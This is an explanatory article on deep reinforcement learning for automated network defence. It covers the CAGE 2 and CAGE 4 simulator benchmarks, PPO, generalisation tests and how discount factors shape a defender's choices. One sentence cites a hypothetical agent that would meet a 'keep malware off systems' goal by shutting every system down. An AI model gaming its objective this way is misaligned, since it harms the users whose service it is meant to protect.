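# Deep reinforcement learning for long-horizon cyber defence: how well it generalises, and how it compares with other agents

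## Network defence as a series of decisions

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to choose and carry out responses to a network intrusion without a person approving each step. At present, monitoring software mostly raises alerts for human operators to handle, with some help from playbooks, which are fixed scripts that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known warning sign appears. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the field's main method over the past five years. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. It appeals to researchers in this field because the effects of a response often come late.

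Researchers train and test these defenders almost entirely in simulators with three kinds of agent. A blue agent defends the network and a red agent attacks it. Green agents represent ordinary users, whose work the defence is meant to protect and whose activity sometimes looks like an attack.

### The stages of an intrusion and the possible responses

An intruder usually enters through a minor machine, such as an office computer whose owner opened a phishing email, and then moves across the network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into five steps. The attacker first discovers which hosts (individual machines) exist on a subnet, a section of the network separated from the others by firewalls. It then discovers which services a chosen host runs, exploits a weakness in one of them to gain access, and escalates that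 access to root (full administrative control). The last step is impact, when the attacker disrupts the service it came for. Root access on one machine usually lets the attacker move to the next, so it repeats the middle steps until it reaches its target.

The defender can interfere at most of these points. It can analyse a host, which reveals suspicious files and processes but takes time. It can remove malicious processes, which works only while the attacker lacks root. Restoring the host to a clean image works even if the attacker has root, but users lose access to the machine for a while. The defender can also set up a decoy, a fake service that no legitimate user needs. An attack on the decoy fails and reveals the attacker. Finally, the defender can isolate a host or a zone by blocking its traffic, which stops the attacker from spreading but also stops legitimate users from connecting.

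Decoys and analysis barely affect users, but they take time the defender could use for other actions. The other responses interrupt users' work whether or not the host was compromised, so a defender that restores a healthy server after a false alarm causes an outage itself. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, describe the task as a trade-off between keeping services useful to clients and limiting the harm from attacks.

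### The decision problem in formal terms

The standard formulation cuts time into steps. At each step the agent selects an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, set this out as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP:

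$$\mathcal{P} = (S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the network can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ gives the rewards, $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability of each observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything except the blue agent, so the attacker and the users are part of $P$, and changing the attacker changes the decision problem even on the same machines.

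A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that turns what the agent knows into a choice of action, or into probabilities over actions. One complete run of the task, from start to final step, is an episode. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At the common setting of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that an action's consequences still count, so both the discount factor and the episode length limit it.

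Network defence is partially observable, unlike a game such as chess, where both players see the whole board. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) define the full state of one small simulated network. For every host, it records how far the attacker has got, which services are running, and which of those services the attacker has scanned. This gives about $10^{39}$ possible states. The defender receives only one of six signals per host. An exploit may raise no alarm, and the host then looks as if the attacker had only scanned it.

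A defender can deal with this by keeping a belief, a probability for every possible state, and revising it after each step:

$$b_t(s) = \eta \, O(o_t \mid s, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1}) \, b_{t-1}(s')$$

The sum gives the probability of each state the network could have moved to since the last step, the factor $O$ weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and $\eta$ rescales the results to add up to one. With $10^{39}$ states, nobody can compute this update exactly. Le and Stadler approximate it with a particle filter, which tracks a sample of plausible states. Many learned defenders don't compute a belief and instead pass the current observation directly to the policy network.

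### How a defender learns

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In rounds, it trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic $V$, which estimates the expected return from a given situation. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) gives the formulas as network-defence researchers use them.

At the start of each training round, the program runs the current policy in the simulator and records every observation, action and reward. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), which trained defenders on two of the CAGE competitions described below, each batch of these records covered 2,048 steps, or about twenty 100-step episodes.

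The algorithm then estimates how much better each action turned out than the critic expected. This quantity is the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = \left(\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}\right) + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicted a return of −12 from some point on. The discounted rewards recorded after that point, plus the critic's estimate of later rewards, came to −7. The action taken at that point therefore has an advantage of +5. The rewards were negative, as they nearly always are in network defence, but the total was higher than predicted, so the policy should choose that action more often in similar situations.

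The last part of the round changes the network's weights $\theta$. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

*Ask the Expert* uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. If an action had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which this sample gives no incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.08. Larger changes are still possible, but clipping removes the reward for them. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the incentive to correct it remains.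 Clipping guards against a single lucky or unlucky batch ruining a policy that worked.

The full objective also subtracts the critic's prediction error and adds a small bonus for varying the choice of actions, which keeps the agent exploring. PPO trains on each batch several times (six in *Ask the Expert*), then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy.

Deep Q-learning, the main alternative, trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep Q-learning can also reuse old experience that PPO would discard.

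### CAGE 2: one defender and a small factory network

Most published comparisons use the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges, a series of public competitions from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership. The challenges run on a simulator called CybORG. The second challenge, CAGE 2, opened in 2022 and became the most popular test for a single defender.

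Its network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. One subnet holds five user machines, another holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. Le and Stadler count 11 hosts, probably because they leave out the defender's machine and the machine User0. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) notes that the defender's machine is not a stationary host in the network and that User0 serves only as the attacker's permanent foothold.

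The attacker starts with root on User0, and the defender can never remove it from that host. Two scripted attackers are active. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without this information and tries to take every host in a subnet before moving on. A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender avoids unnecessary actions. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the organisers ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and length.

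Kiely and colleagues, who are among the organisers, give the reward at each step as

$$R = -0.1(h - 1) - v - c - 10m$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root, $v$ the number of servers, $c$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero. Restoring a user machine thus costs as much as leaving it in the attacker's hands for ten steps. Judged on that machine alone, a Restore late in the episode is a waste. It pays because of what the attacker would do from there, taking servers at one point per step each and then the operational server at ten more. To give an idea of the scale, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, reproduce the organisers' baselines for 100 steps against B-line: a defender that does nothing scores about −1,134, one that picks actions at random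 −727, one that only ever restores −184, and a basic PPO agent −30.

Published counts of the defender's actions differ. The organisers give 145, and *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) shows the arithmetic. Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other eleven commands (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight types of decoy) can each target any of the 13 hosts, giving 2 + 11 × 13 = 145 actions. The documentation lists only seven decoys, but the code has eight.

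A figure of 158 also circulates, but its origin is unclear. It equals 2 + 12 × 13, the total with one more host command. The extra command may be Misinform, which the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian agency that helped to run the series, added to the first challenge in November 2021. CAGE 2 replaced Misinform with the separate decoys, so counting it along with them would give 158. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, whereas the figure of 145 has a known derivation.

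Smaller action counts can be explained with more confidence. Emerson and colleagues built MiniCAGE, a much faster reimplementation that merges the decoys into one action per host and automatically places the strongest one available. *SoK* (2026), a study of pitfalls in DRL for security, reports 53 actions for MiniCAGE, but *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which also used it, reports 145. The difference matters when comparing results because an agent that doesn't have to choose a decoy for each host has an easier problem to learn.

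### CAGE 4: five defenders and a network that varies

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, is much closer to a working organisation. It simulates a military base that coordinates drones. Four defenders each guard one security zone, and a fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines. The simulator picks new numbers at random for each run, so the seven defended zones can have 28 to 112 hosts in total.

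Each defender sees only part of the network, through a vector of numbers about its own zone. The vector records whether the simulator has flagged a suspicious process or connection on each host, which traffic the firewalls block, which traffic they should block under the current policy, and the phase of the mission. Defenders can also send one another eight-bit messages. The headquarters defender's vector has 210 entries, while the others have 92, which an optional setting pads with zeros to the same length. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) treats the task as a decentralised POMDP, in which five policies act separately on partial observations.

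Blocking or allowing traffic takes the defender one step, Analyse and decoy placement take two, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. The defender cannot cancel an action it has begun, and Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any instruction sent to a defender that is still busy. An exploit takes the attacker four steps, so the attacker can finish breaking into one machine while the defender is still restoring another.

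Green agents run on every host. They do local work or contact services, and occasionally set off a false alert or let in a new attacker by opening a phishing email. Most of the penalties depend on these simulated users. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, when they access a compromised service, and when an attacker carries out an impact action. The simulator also deducts a point for each Restore, a penalty that the published reward tables omit. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases with different penalties. Each time a user's work fails in Operational Zone A, the team loses one point in the first phase and ten while that zone's mission is active. A defender may therefore do better to accept disruption early so that the zone is free of attackers before its mission begins.

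| | CAGE 2 | CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 1 | 5, sharing the penalties |
| Network | 13 hosts, always the same | 4 to 16 hosts per zone, redrawn at random |
| Episode | 30, 50 or 100 steps | 500 steps in three phases |
| Defender's actions | Each takes one step | One to five steps |
| Standard attackers | B-line, Meander, Sleep | One type, choosing its moves at random |
| Official test | 1,000 episodes per attacker and length | 100 episodes |

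### Two meanings of long-horizon generalisation

"Long-horizon generalisation" can mean acting well over many steps, so that a choice at step 20 takes account of damage at step 90, or carrying a policy over to situations that were not in training. A defender may have either ability without the other. For example, Wolk and colleagues tested a rule that restores whatever raised an alert. It scored a very poor total of −824 over the CAGE 2 tests because it does not account for later consequences, but its score changed by only a few per cent when they altered the network. Their best learned defender scored much better on the original network, at −57, but fell to −172 on one of the altered ones.

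The problem an agent faces in use can differ in several ways from the one it trained on. For example, the episode may be longer. One of Wolk and colleagues' agents was their best against Meander over 30 steps but among their worst over 100, which they thought might be due to its training schedule.

The network may differ from the training network in topology (which hosts and subnets it has and how they connect) or in size. A standard neural network cannot handle a change in size because its input and output dimensions are fixed. CAGE 2, for example, describes each host with four fixed positions in a 52-bit vector and gives each host its own eleven actions, so a fourteenth host would need a larger input and output. Rearranging the same hosts keeps the dimensions the same, but what the agent learned about particular positions is then wrong.

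The attacker may follow a different strategy, and users may behave differently too. User traffic gets less attention than it deserves. The CAGE 2 scenario includes a green agent to simulate users, but according to Nyberg and Johnson the official evaluation leaves it out, so a defender can score highly without ever having encountered ordinary user activity. Finally, all of these can change at once in the move from a simulator to a real network, known as the sim-to-real gap, and events no longer arrive in turns.

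A score shows how well an agent handles such changes only if the test includes them. The official CAGE 2 test uses the training problem. Competitors had the network and all the scripted attackers in advance, and the evaluation differed from training only in its random draws, so a good result shows that the agent learned that problem. Zero-shot testing runs the trained policy in a situation absent from training, without any retraining. To do this, Nyberg and Johnson trained against Meander only, kept B-line for the evaluation, and created six further networks by removing hosts one at a time.

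In a useful early study, Wolk and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same six agents, which are now old. Swapping two enterprise servers, with their operating systems, roughly tripled the losses of the strongest agents, probably because the decoys they had learned to place no longer suited those machines. Adding attack paths, which the researchers considered a much more likely change in practice, worsened the best agent's performance by about a quarter. They also tested a modified version of the Meander attacker that wastes turns on machines it already holds. The untrained baselines all did better against this weaker attacker, but five of the six learned defenders did worse, one by 64 per cent.

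CAGE 4 falls between the two kinds of test. The number of hosts and the services they run vary, so a defender cannot rely on one memorised layout. But the variation stays within a published range, the arrangement of zones is fixed, and competitors could train against the attacker used in the official evaluation.

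## Why deep reinforcement learning became the main method

Ten years ago, DRL played almost no part in automated network defence. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found that machine learning was almost absent from the contest. The teams relied mostly on techniques people had worked out in advance. Two policy research centres, CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET at Georgetown University in Washington, produced the study, which is also a useful history of the field.

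### From games to cyber gyms

Reinforcement learning was already famous for playing games. A 2013 paper showed it learning simple Atari games, AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and a later agent beat experts at the video game Dota 2. Lohn and colleagues consider Dota 2 less prestigious than Go but closer to cybersecurity, because its interface is more complicated and its players do more kinds of tasks.

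These successes drew researchers in, and so did OpenAI's gym format, a standard wrapper for simulations. A wrapped simulation takes an action from any agent and returns an observation and a reward. In the usual beginner's example, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The common format lets a network specialist build a simulator and a machine-learning specialist train an agent in it, without either having to master the other's work.

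Security researchers were slow to adopt deep reinforcement learning. In 2020 one of the most advanced public tools came from an undergraduate thesis. Lohn and colleagues counted five times as many applications of reinforcement learning in detecting attacks as in responding to them. A NATO workshop in 2017 and an article in a US National Security Agency journal in 2018 helped to define autonomous defence as a goal. Simulators in the gym format, or cyber gyms, followed. CybORG, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and FARLAND, from the National Security Agency and the research organisation MITRE, all date from 2021. Canada's CyGIL and Britain's Yawning Titan appeared in 2022. Some of these were mainly for training attackers, and several were never public. CybORG was open, designed for defence and fairly detailed, which helps to explain why the CAGE competitions and so much later research use it.

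### The argument and its premises

The case for DRL combines five premises:

1. Responses have delayed effects, so the method must take later consequences into account.
2. There are too few labelled examples of correct responses for supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce known answers.
3. A network has too many possible states for a table of answers or an exact solution.
4. A neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states it has never met.
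5. Simulators make it cheap to run the many trials that learning requires.

Ransomware that has spread through part of a network illustrates the delayed effects. In *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025) describe the response as disconnecting the infected machines, removing the ransomware, then restoring the data from backups without letting the infection return. They argue that most supervised and unsupervised learning solves single-step problems and so can't plan this sequence. That is a good reason not to rely on a classifier that maps each alert to an action, but it doesn't favour DRL over planning or tree search, which also evaluate sequences of actions.

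Labelled attack data exist, but labels showing the best response to an attack are scarce. Vyas and colleagues mention testbeds whose developers log and label every step of an attack, but those labels only identify malicious activity. Records of what human operators did in past incidents don't fill the gap, because nobody knows how the incident would have gone if they had acted differently. The shortage is less severe in a simulator, where a researcher can rerun an incident with several responses, label the one that turned out best and train a supervised model on the results.

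A drawback of training without labels is that someone must define a reward instead. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by turning them all off.

The premise about the number of states is easiest to judge against the method that came before DRL, tabular Q-learning. This method keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, give the rule for updating an entry:

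$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the entry. If the entry is −12 and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action is −7, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry to −11.5. *Bridging Automated to Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Applebaum, Dennler and colleagues, 2022) analysed this method, tabular Q-learning, as a foundation for autonomous defence. By then, DRL agents were already winning the CAGE competitions.

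A table soon becomes too large. In CAGE 2, it only has to cover what the defender observes, not all $10^{39}$ states, but a 52-bit observation and 145 actions still give about $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ entries. Most of those observations never occur, yet an agent that visited only a millionth of the entries would still have hundreds of billions to learn. By contrast, Lohn and colleagues found that the winning CAGE 2 agent's neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total; AlphaGo's network had 8.2 million.

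A neural network helps less with large numbers of actions. Palmer and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates and deletes firewall rules, choosing for each whether it allows or denies traffic, a source, a destination, a protocol and a port. With 13 machines, two protocols and ten ports, that makes 2 × 2 × 13 × 12 × 2 × 10 = 12,480 possible actions, and a standard policy network needs an output for each. The agent can instead choose each field separately, which needs far fewer outputs but allows meaningless combinations, such as deleting a rule that doesn't exist. Palmer and colleagues, who work at the defence company BAE Systems, conclude that "out of the box" DRL does not scale well to many real situations. DRL is also not the only choice when an exact solution is impossible, because planners can approximate one too, as Hammar and colleagues did with their tree search for CAGE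 2.

The fourth premise is the only one that specifically favours neural networks. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a neural network changes weights that affect its output in many states, so what it learns in one state also changes its estimates for states with similar inputs. This helps if similar inputs call for similar responses, but they may not. For example, two observations can differ only in whether an alert comes from an office computer or from the server that runs the factory. Neural networks therefore make generalisation possible, but each defender has to be tested for it. Lohn and colleagues, citing Wolk and colleagues' tests on altered computer networks, reported that agents were often fitted so closely to their training scenario that slight changes caused problems.

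There is strong evidence that simulated trials take little computing time. Lohn and colleagues timed the winning CAGE 2 agent and found that the simulator took an average of 3.15 milliseconds per step and the agent took 0.97 milliseconds to choose an action. Updating the neural networks took 232 milliseconds but happened only once every 20,000 steps. At those speeds, a million steps of training take about 70 minutes. Rice and colleagues point out that nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a production network. But the trials are fast partly because the simulation is crude. Training on Dota 2, a much more complicated simulation, took ten months. Fast trials also benefit other approaches, since planners can use the same simulator to look ahead and people who write rules can use it to test them.

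### What the preference was based on

Together, the premises make DRL a sensible method to try. The influential early studies did not compare it with other methods on the same task, so they could not show that it is the best available.

Lohn and colleagues said they concentrated on reinforcement learning because research on it in cyber defence was growing and it had shown promising results in other domains. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 23 experts and examined the code of existing simulators and agents. Their experiments examined the size of the problems and the cost of computing, but did not compare reinforcement learning with rival methods. The growth in research shows that researchers expected the method to work, but some of that growth came from the method's results in games, so the two reasons are not independent. Lohn and colleagues also explained why games are a poor guide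 to cyber defence. The rules of chess and Go are simple to program and players always see the board accurately, while a network defender may be looking at false information.

Vyas and colleagues named DRL the "most optimal" algorithm for autonomous defenders in the literature. They assessed 55 papers against requirements such as coping with changes to the network, making sequential decisions and explaining actions. Another requirement was a "deep" architecture, meaning a neural network with several layers. Five of the 15 studies of defenders in custom simulators met it, and all five used DRL. A planner could not have met it, however well it defended the network. They justify this requirement by the complexity of real networks, but whether that complexity calls for a deep network is the question at issue. The review is therefore weak evidence that DRL outperforms the alternatives, though it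 is a good guide to what existing agents lack.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, produced one of the most quotable results. According to its press release *Cybersecurity Defenders Are Expanding Their AI Toolbox* (2023), DRL stopped sophisticated simulated attackers up to 95 per cent of the time. The underlying study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023), compared four DRL algorithms: deep Q-learning (DQN), PPO, and two other actor-critic methods, A2C and A3C. It did not compare them with a rule-based defender, a planner, a tabular method, or even a defender that does nothing or acts at random.

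In their simulation, an attacker uses a sequence of techniques to try to steal data, encrypt it or shut down a machine. The defender can do nothing, remove every process connected with the last attack step, or choose one of 21 measures that block particular operations in advance. The three attackers differ in skill and persistence. The least capable succeeds in 75 per cent of its unblocked attempts and gives up after four failures. The most capable succeeds in 95 per cent and gives up after seven, and the defender's alerts about it are less accurate. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the possible attack sequences and tested them on the rest.

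| Attacks stopped before the final stage (%) | Least capable attacker | Middle attacker | Most capable attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.3 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| PPO | 87.9 | 58.5 | 63.2 |
| A3C | 89.4 | 66.7 | 42.8 |
| A2C | 76.9 | 80.0 | 51.9 |

The 95 per cent figure is the best of twelve results, and it came against the middle attacker. Without a baseline, it is hard to know how much of it is due to learning. Even an undefended system would sometimes survive the least capable attacker, which fails a quarter of the time and stops after four failures.

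The problem is also too small to test the main arguments for DRL. The state records how far the attacker has got (15 techniques plus a start and an end) but not which machines it holds. With 17 states and 23 actions, a table would need only 391 entries. A table could have handled the unseen attack sequences as well, since they are mostly new orderings of familiar techniques and the defender responds to the attacker's current position. The horizon is short too, because the discount factor that worked best, 0.8, reduces a penalty ten steps away to about 11 per cent of its full value. Dutta and colleagues do show that DQN did better than three related algorithms on this small problem.

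Other comparisons also stay within reinforcement learning. *Employing Deep Reinforcement Learning to Cyber-Attack Simulation for Enhancing Cybersecurity* compares ordinary Q-learning with DQN, actor-critic and PPO. The actor-critic agent did best, but all of these agents were attackers. The CAGE competitions came closer to an open contest, and Vyas and colleagues record that agents combining PPO with a hierarchy of policies won the first two. Those wins are evidence in DRL's favour, but a competition can rank only the methods that people enter, and these took place while interest in reinforcement learning was growing rapidly. Hammar and colleagues published their tree search only in 2024, when DRL was already the standard choice.

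### Learning without human knowledge

A more recent argument for reinforcement learning contrasts it with agents built on pre-trained generative models, such as language models. Hicks and colleagues, reporting on their 2025 workshop, say the unique advantage of reinforcement learning is that an agent can learn to reach a goal entirely by interacting with its environment, without prior human knowledge. They think this matters especially in security because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when designing a system. An agent that doesn't start from those assumptions might find defences that people would miss.

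In practice, the agent depends on much human knowledge supplied before training, as the same paper describes. Experts usually design the reward, for example by deducting two points when an attacker compromises a host and one when the defender restores it. They also write the list of actions, for which the paper recommends masks that rule out invalid ones, and program the simulator, including the attacker and the ordinary users. The penalty for a Restore in the CAGE 2 reward formula is one such human judgement. If it is wrong for a particular organisation, more training will fit the agent more closely to that wrong penalty.

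The winning CAGE 2 agent relied on its designers even more. Lohn and colleagues found that it considered only 36 of the available actions and had separate networks for the two active attackers, whose strategies the designers knew in advance. According to Vyas and colleagues, it also placed decoys greedily, taking the best immediate option instead of learning a long-term plan for them.

A deep reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to be told which response suits which situation, and it may find combinations that its designers did not think of. But it still depends on human assumptions, because the simulated network it trains on is built from somebody's beliefs about networks and attackers. A real attacker can exploit any of those beliefs that are wrong. Chess agents don't have this problem because their simulators use the actual rules of chess, so whatever they learn applies to the real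 game.

Hicks and colleagues think the main bottleneck is turning a particular defence problem into a suitable reinforcement learning task, rather than choosing an algorithm such as PPO or DQN, and their paper is mainly about building better environments. The PNNL results did differ by algorithm, with DQN stopping 95 per cent of the middle attacker's attempts and PPO only 58.5 per cent. But Dutta and colleagues suggest that the actor-critic methods simply needed more training, and a gap on so small a problem is weak evidence about larger ones. The workshop's participants all had experience of reinforcement learning for cyber defence, so their agreement is better evidence about how to use the method than about whether to use it. If the formulation of the problem is the bottleneck, better simulators and clearer goals should help planners and hand-written rules as well.

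### Use in production

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any organisation uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning in production. Lohn and colleagues found no operational autonomous defence system in 2023. Vyas and colleagues reported that development was confined to simulation and to emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues still knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses this way. Secret or proprietary use remains possible, because intelligence agencies and security companies have reasons not to publish this information.

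Research has moved somewhat closer to real equipment. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that transferred an agent from a simulator to a real system with some success, after considerable engineering work. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research into an agent for industrial systems that trained on 14 days of traffic, reads six packet counts and decides whether to reboot a live process.

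Organisations already use other forms of automation, such as playbooks. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a group of AI agents that cut average detection and response times by 40 per cent in a large telecoms operator's 5G network. A learned policy would therefore have to improve on these systems, not just on manual work.

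## Learning from consequences that arrive late

DRL can learn from late effects only if it can trace them to the decisions that caused them. Suppose a defender places a decoy at step 20 and, because of it, an attacker fails to take a server at step 90. The defender took 69 other actions in between, and the training program has to estimate how much the decoy and each of those actions contributed to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It becomes harder when an action takes several steps, and harder still when several defenders share one reward.

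### How a late penalty reaches an earlier decision

PPO's critic estimates each state's value, the expected return under the current policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The simplest way to learn these values is to play each episode to its end, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate towards the total. But much of what happens later in an episode has nothing to do with the action being valued, so these totals vary widely and the program needs many episodes to average out the noise.

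The alternative is bootstrapping, which updates one estimate with the help of another. After each step, the program compares its estimate for the old state with the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the new state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an attacker takes an office computer, then an enterprise server, then the operational server, and disrupts it one step later, for a penalty of 10 points. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor is 0.99 and, for simplicity, each update corrects the whole error. The first time this happens, only the estimate for losing the operational server changes, falling to −10. The second time, the estimate for losing the enterprise server falls to −9.9, and the third time, the estimate for losing the office computer falls to −9.8. From then on, an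 action that lets the attacker take the office computer immediately produces a large negative error, although the real penalty is still three steps away.

Bootstrapping is less noisy, but it passes on any mistakes in the critic's estimates. PPO programs usually mix the two approaches through generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this equals the advantage formula given earlier, which uses all the recorded rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, it uses only the next reward and the critic. Many programs set $\lambda$ to about 0.95. At that setting, an error 70 steps after an action changes that action's advantage by 1.4 per cent of the error's size, compared with 49 per cent at $\lambda = 1$. Most of the credit for a distant effect therefore has to pass back through the critic's estimates, one state at a time.

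A critic can credit an action before its consequences arrive only if the critic's input shows what the action changed. In CAGE 2, four bits describe each host. Two record whether someone has scanned or exploited it, and two record the attacker's level of access (Foley, Wang and colleagues, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). None records a decoy, so the critic's input looks the same after the defender places one. Its estimate of future reward therefore cannot rise until an attacker hits the decoy, perhaps dozens of steps later. This may be one reason the winner of CAGE 2 chose its decoys greedily.

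### How far ahead an agent looks

The discount factor limits how much a late reward can matter, however well the algorithm assigns credit. The weights on all future rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This sum, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at 0.99 they carry 37 per cent of the total weight. A reward 500 steps away, the length of a CAGE 4 episode, keeps about 61 per cent of its weight at 0.999 but 0.7 per cent at 0.99.

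In CAGE 4, for example, a failure that carries a one-point penalty early on carries a ten-point penalty while the zone's mission is active. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will accept a one-point loss now to avoid a ten-point loss less than about 229 steps away. With a factor of 0.9, the limit is about 22 steps, so the agent would hardly prepare for the mission.

A higher discount factor also makes the critic's task harder, because the return includes more random events and the total to predict is larger and more variable. The right setting also depends on how much real time a step represents. Hicks and colleagues point out that a fixed discount factor and a fixed episode length both normally assume that every step takes the same time. An effective horizon of 100 steps covers less than two minutes of an intrusion with one-second steps and an hour and forty minutes with one-minute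 steps, both too short to cover an intruder who waits for weeks.

### When a Restore is worth its cost

A simple example shows how strongly the discount factor affects a defender's behaviour. Suppose that a Restore costs 1 point and takes five steps, as in CAGE 4, and that a host in the attacker's hands loses 0.1 points per step, as an ordinary host does in CAGE 2. Without a Restore, the losses continue indefinitely. With one, they stop after five steps, so the discounted saving is

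$$0.1\sum_{k=5}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \frac{0.1\,\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}$$

If the defender thinks the attacker holds the host with probability $p$, the Restore pays when $p$ times this saving is more than 1.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Discounted saving | Restore pays if the probability of compromise is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.59 | Never pays |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.5 | 10.5% |
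| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99.5 | 1.0% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy for the objective the designers chose is to leave the attacker in place, even when the agent is certain of the compromise, so more training would not help. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent should reinstall a machine if it estimates a one per cent chance that the machine is compromised, which few administrators would accept.

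The end of an episode has a similar effect to a low discount factor. With 30 steps left and a factor of 0.99, the Restore is worthwhile only if the probability is above 47 per cent, and with 16 steps or fewer it is never worthwhile. If the attacker has a 5 per cent chance per step of retaking a clean host, the saving at 0.99 falls from 9.5 to 1.6 points and the threshold rises to 63 per cent. A defender that only restores machines, without closing the route the attacker used, therefore gains much less from each Restore than the table suggests.

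The example also shows why actions that gather information are hard to learn. Suppose Analyse takes two steps and always reveals whether the attacker holds the host. At a discount factor of 0.99, analysing first is better than restoring at once unless the defender is already at least about 86 per cent sure that the attacker holds the host. But Analyse removes no attacker and earns no reward. Its value comes entirely from a later Restore or from avoiding one, so the agent can learn to use Analyse only if it credits the action for those later effects.

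### Actions that last several steps

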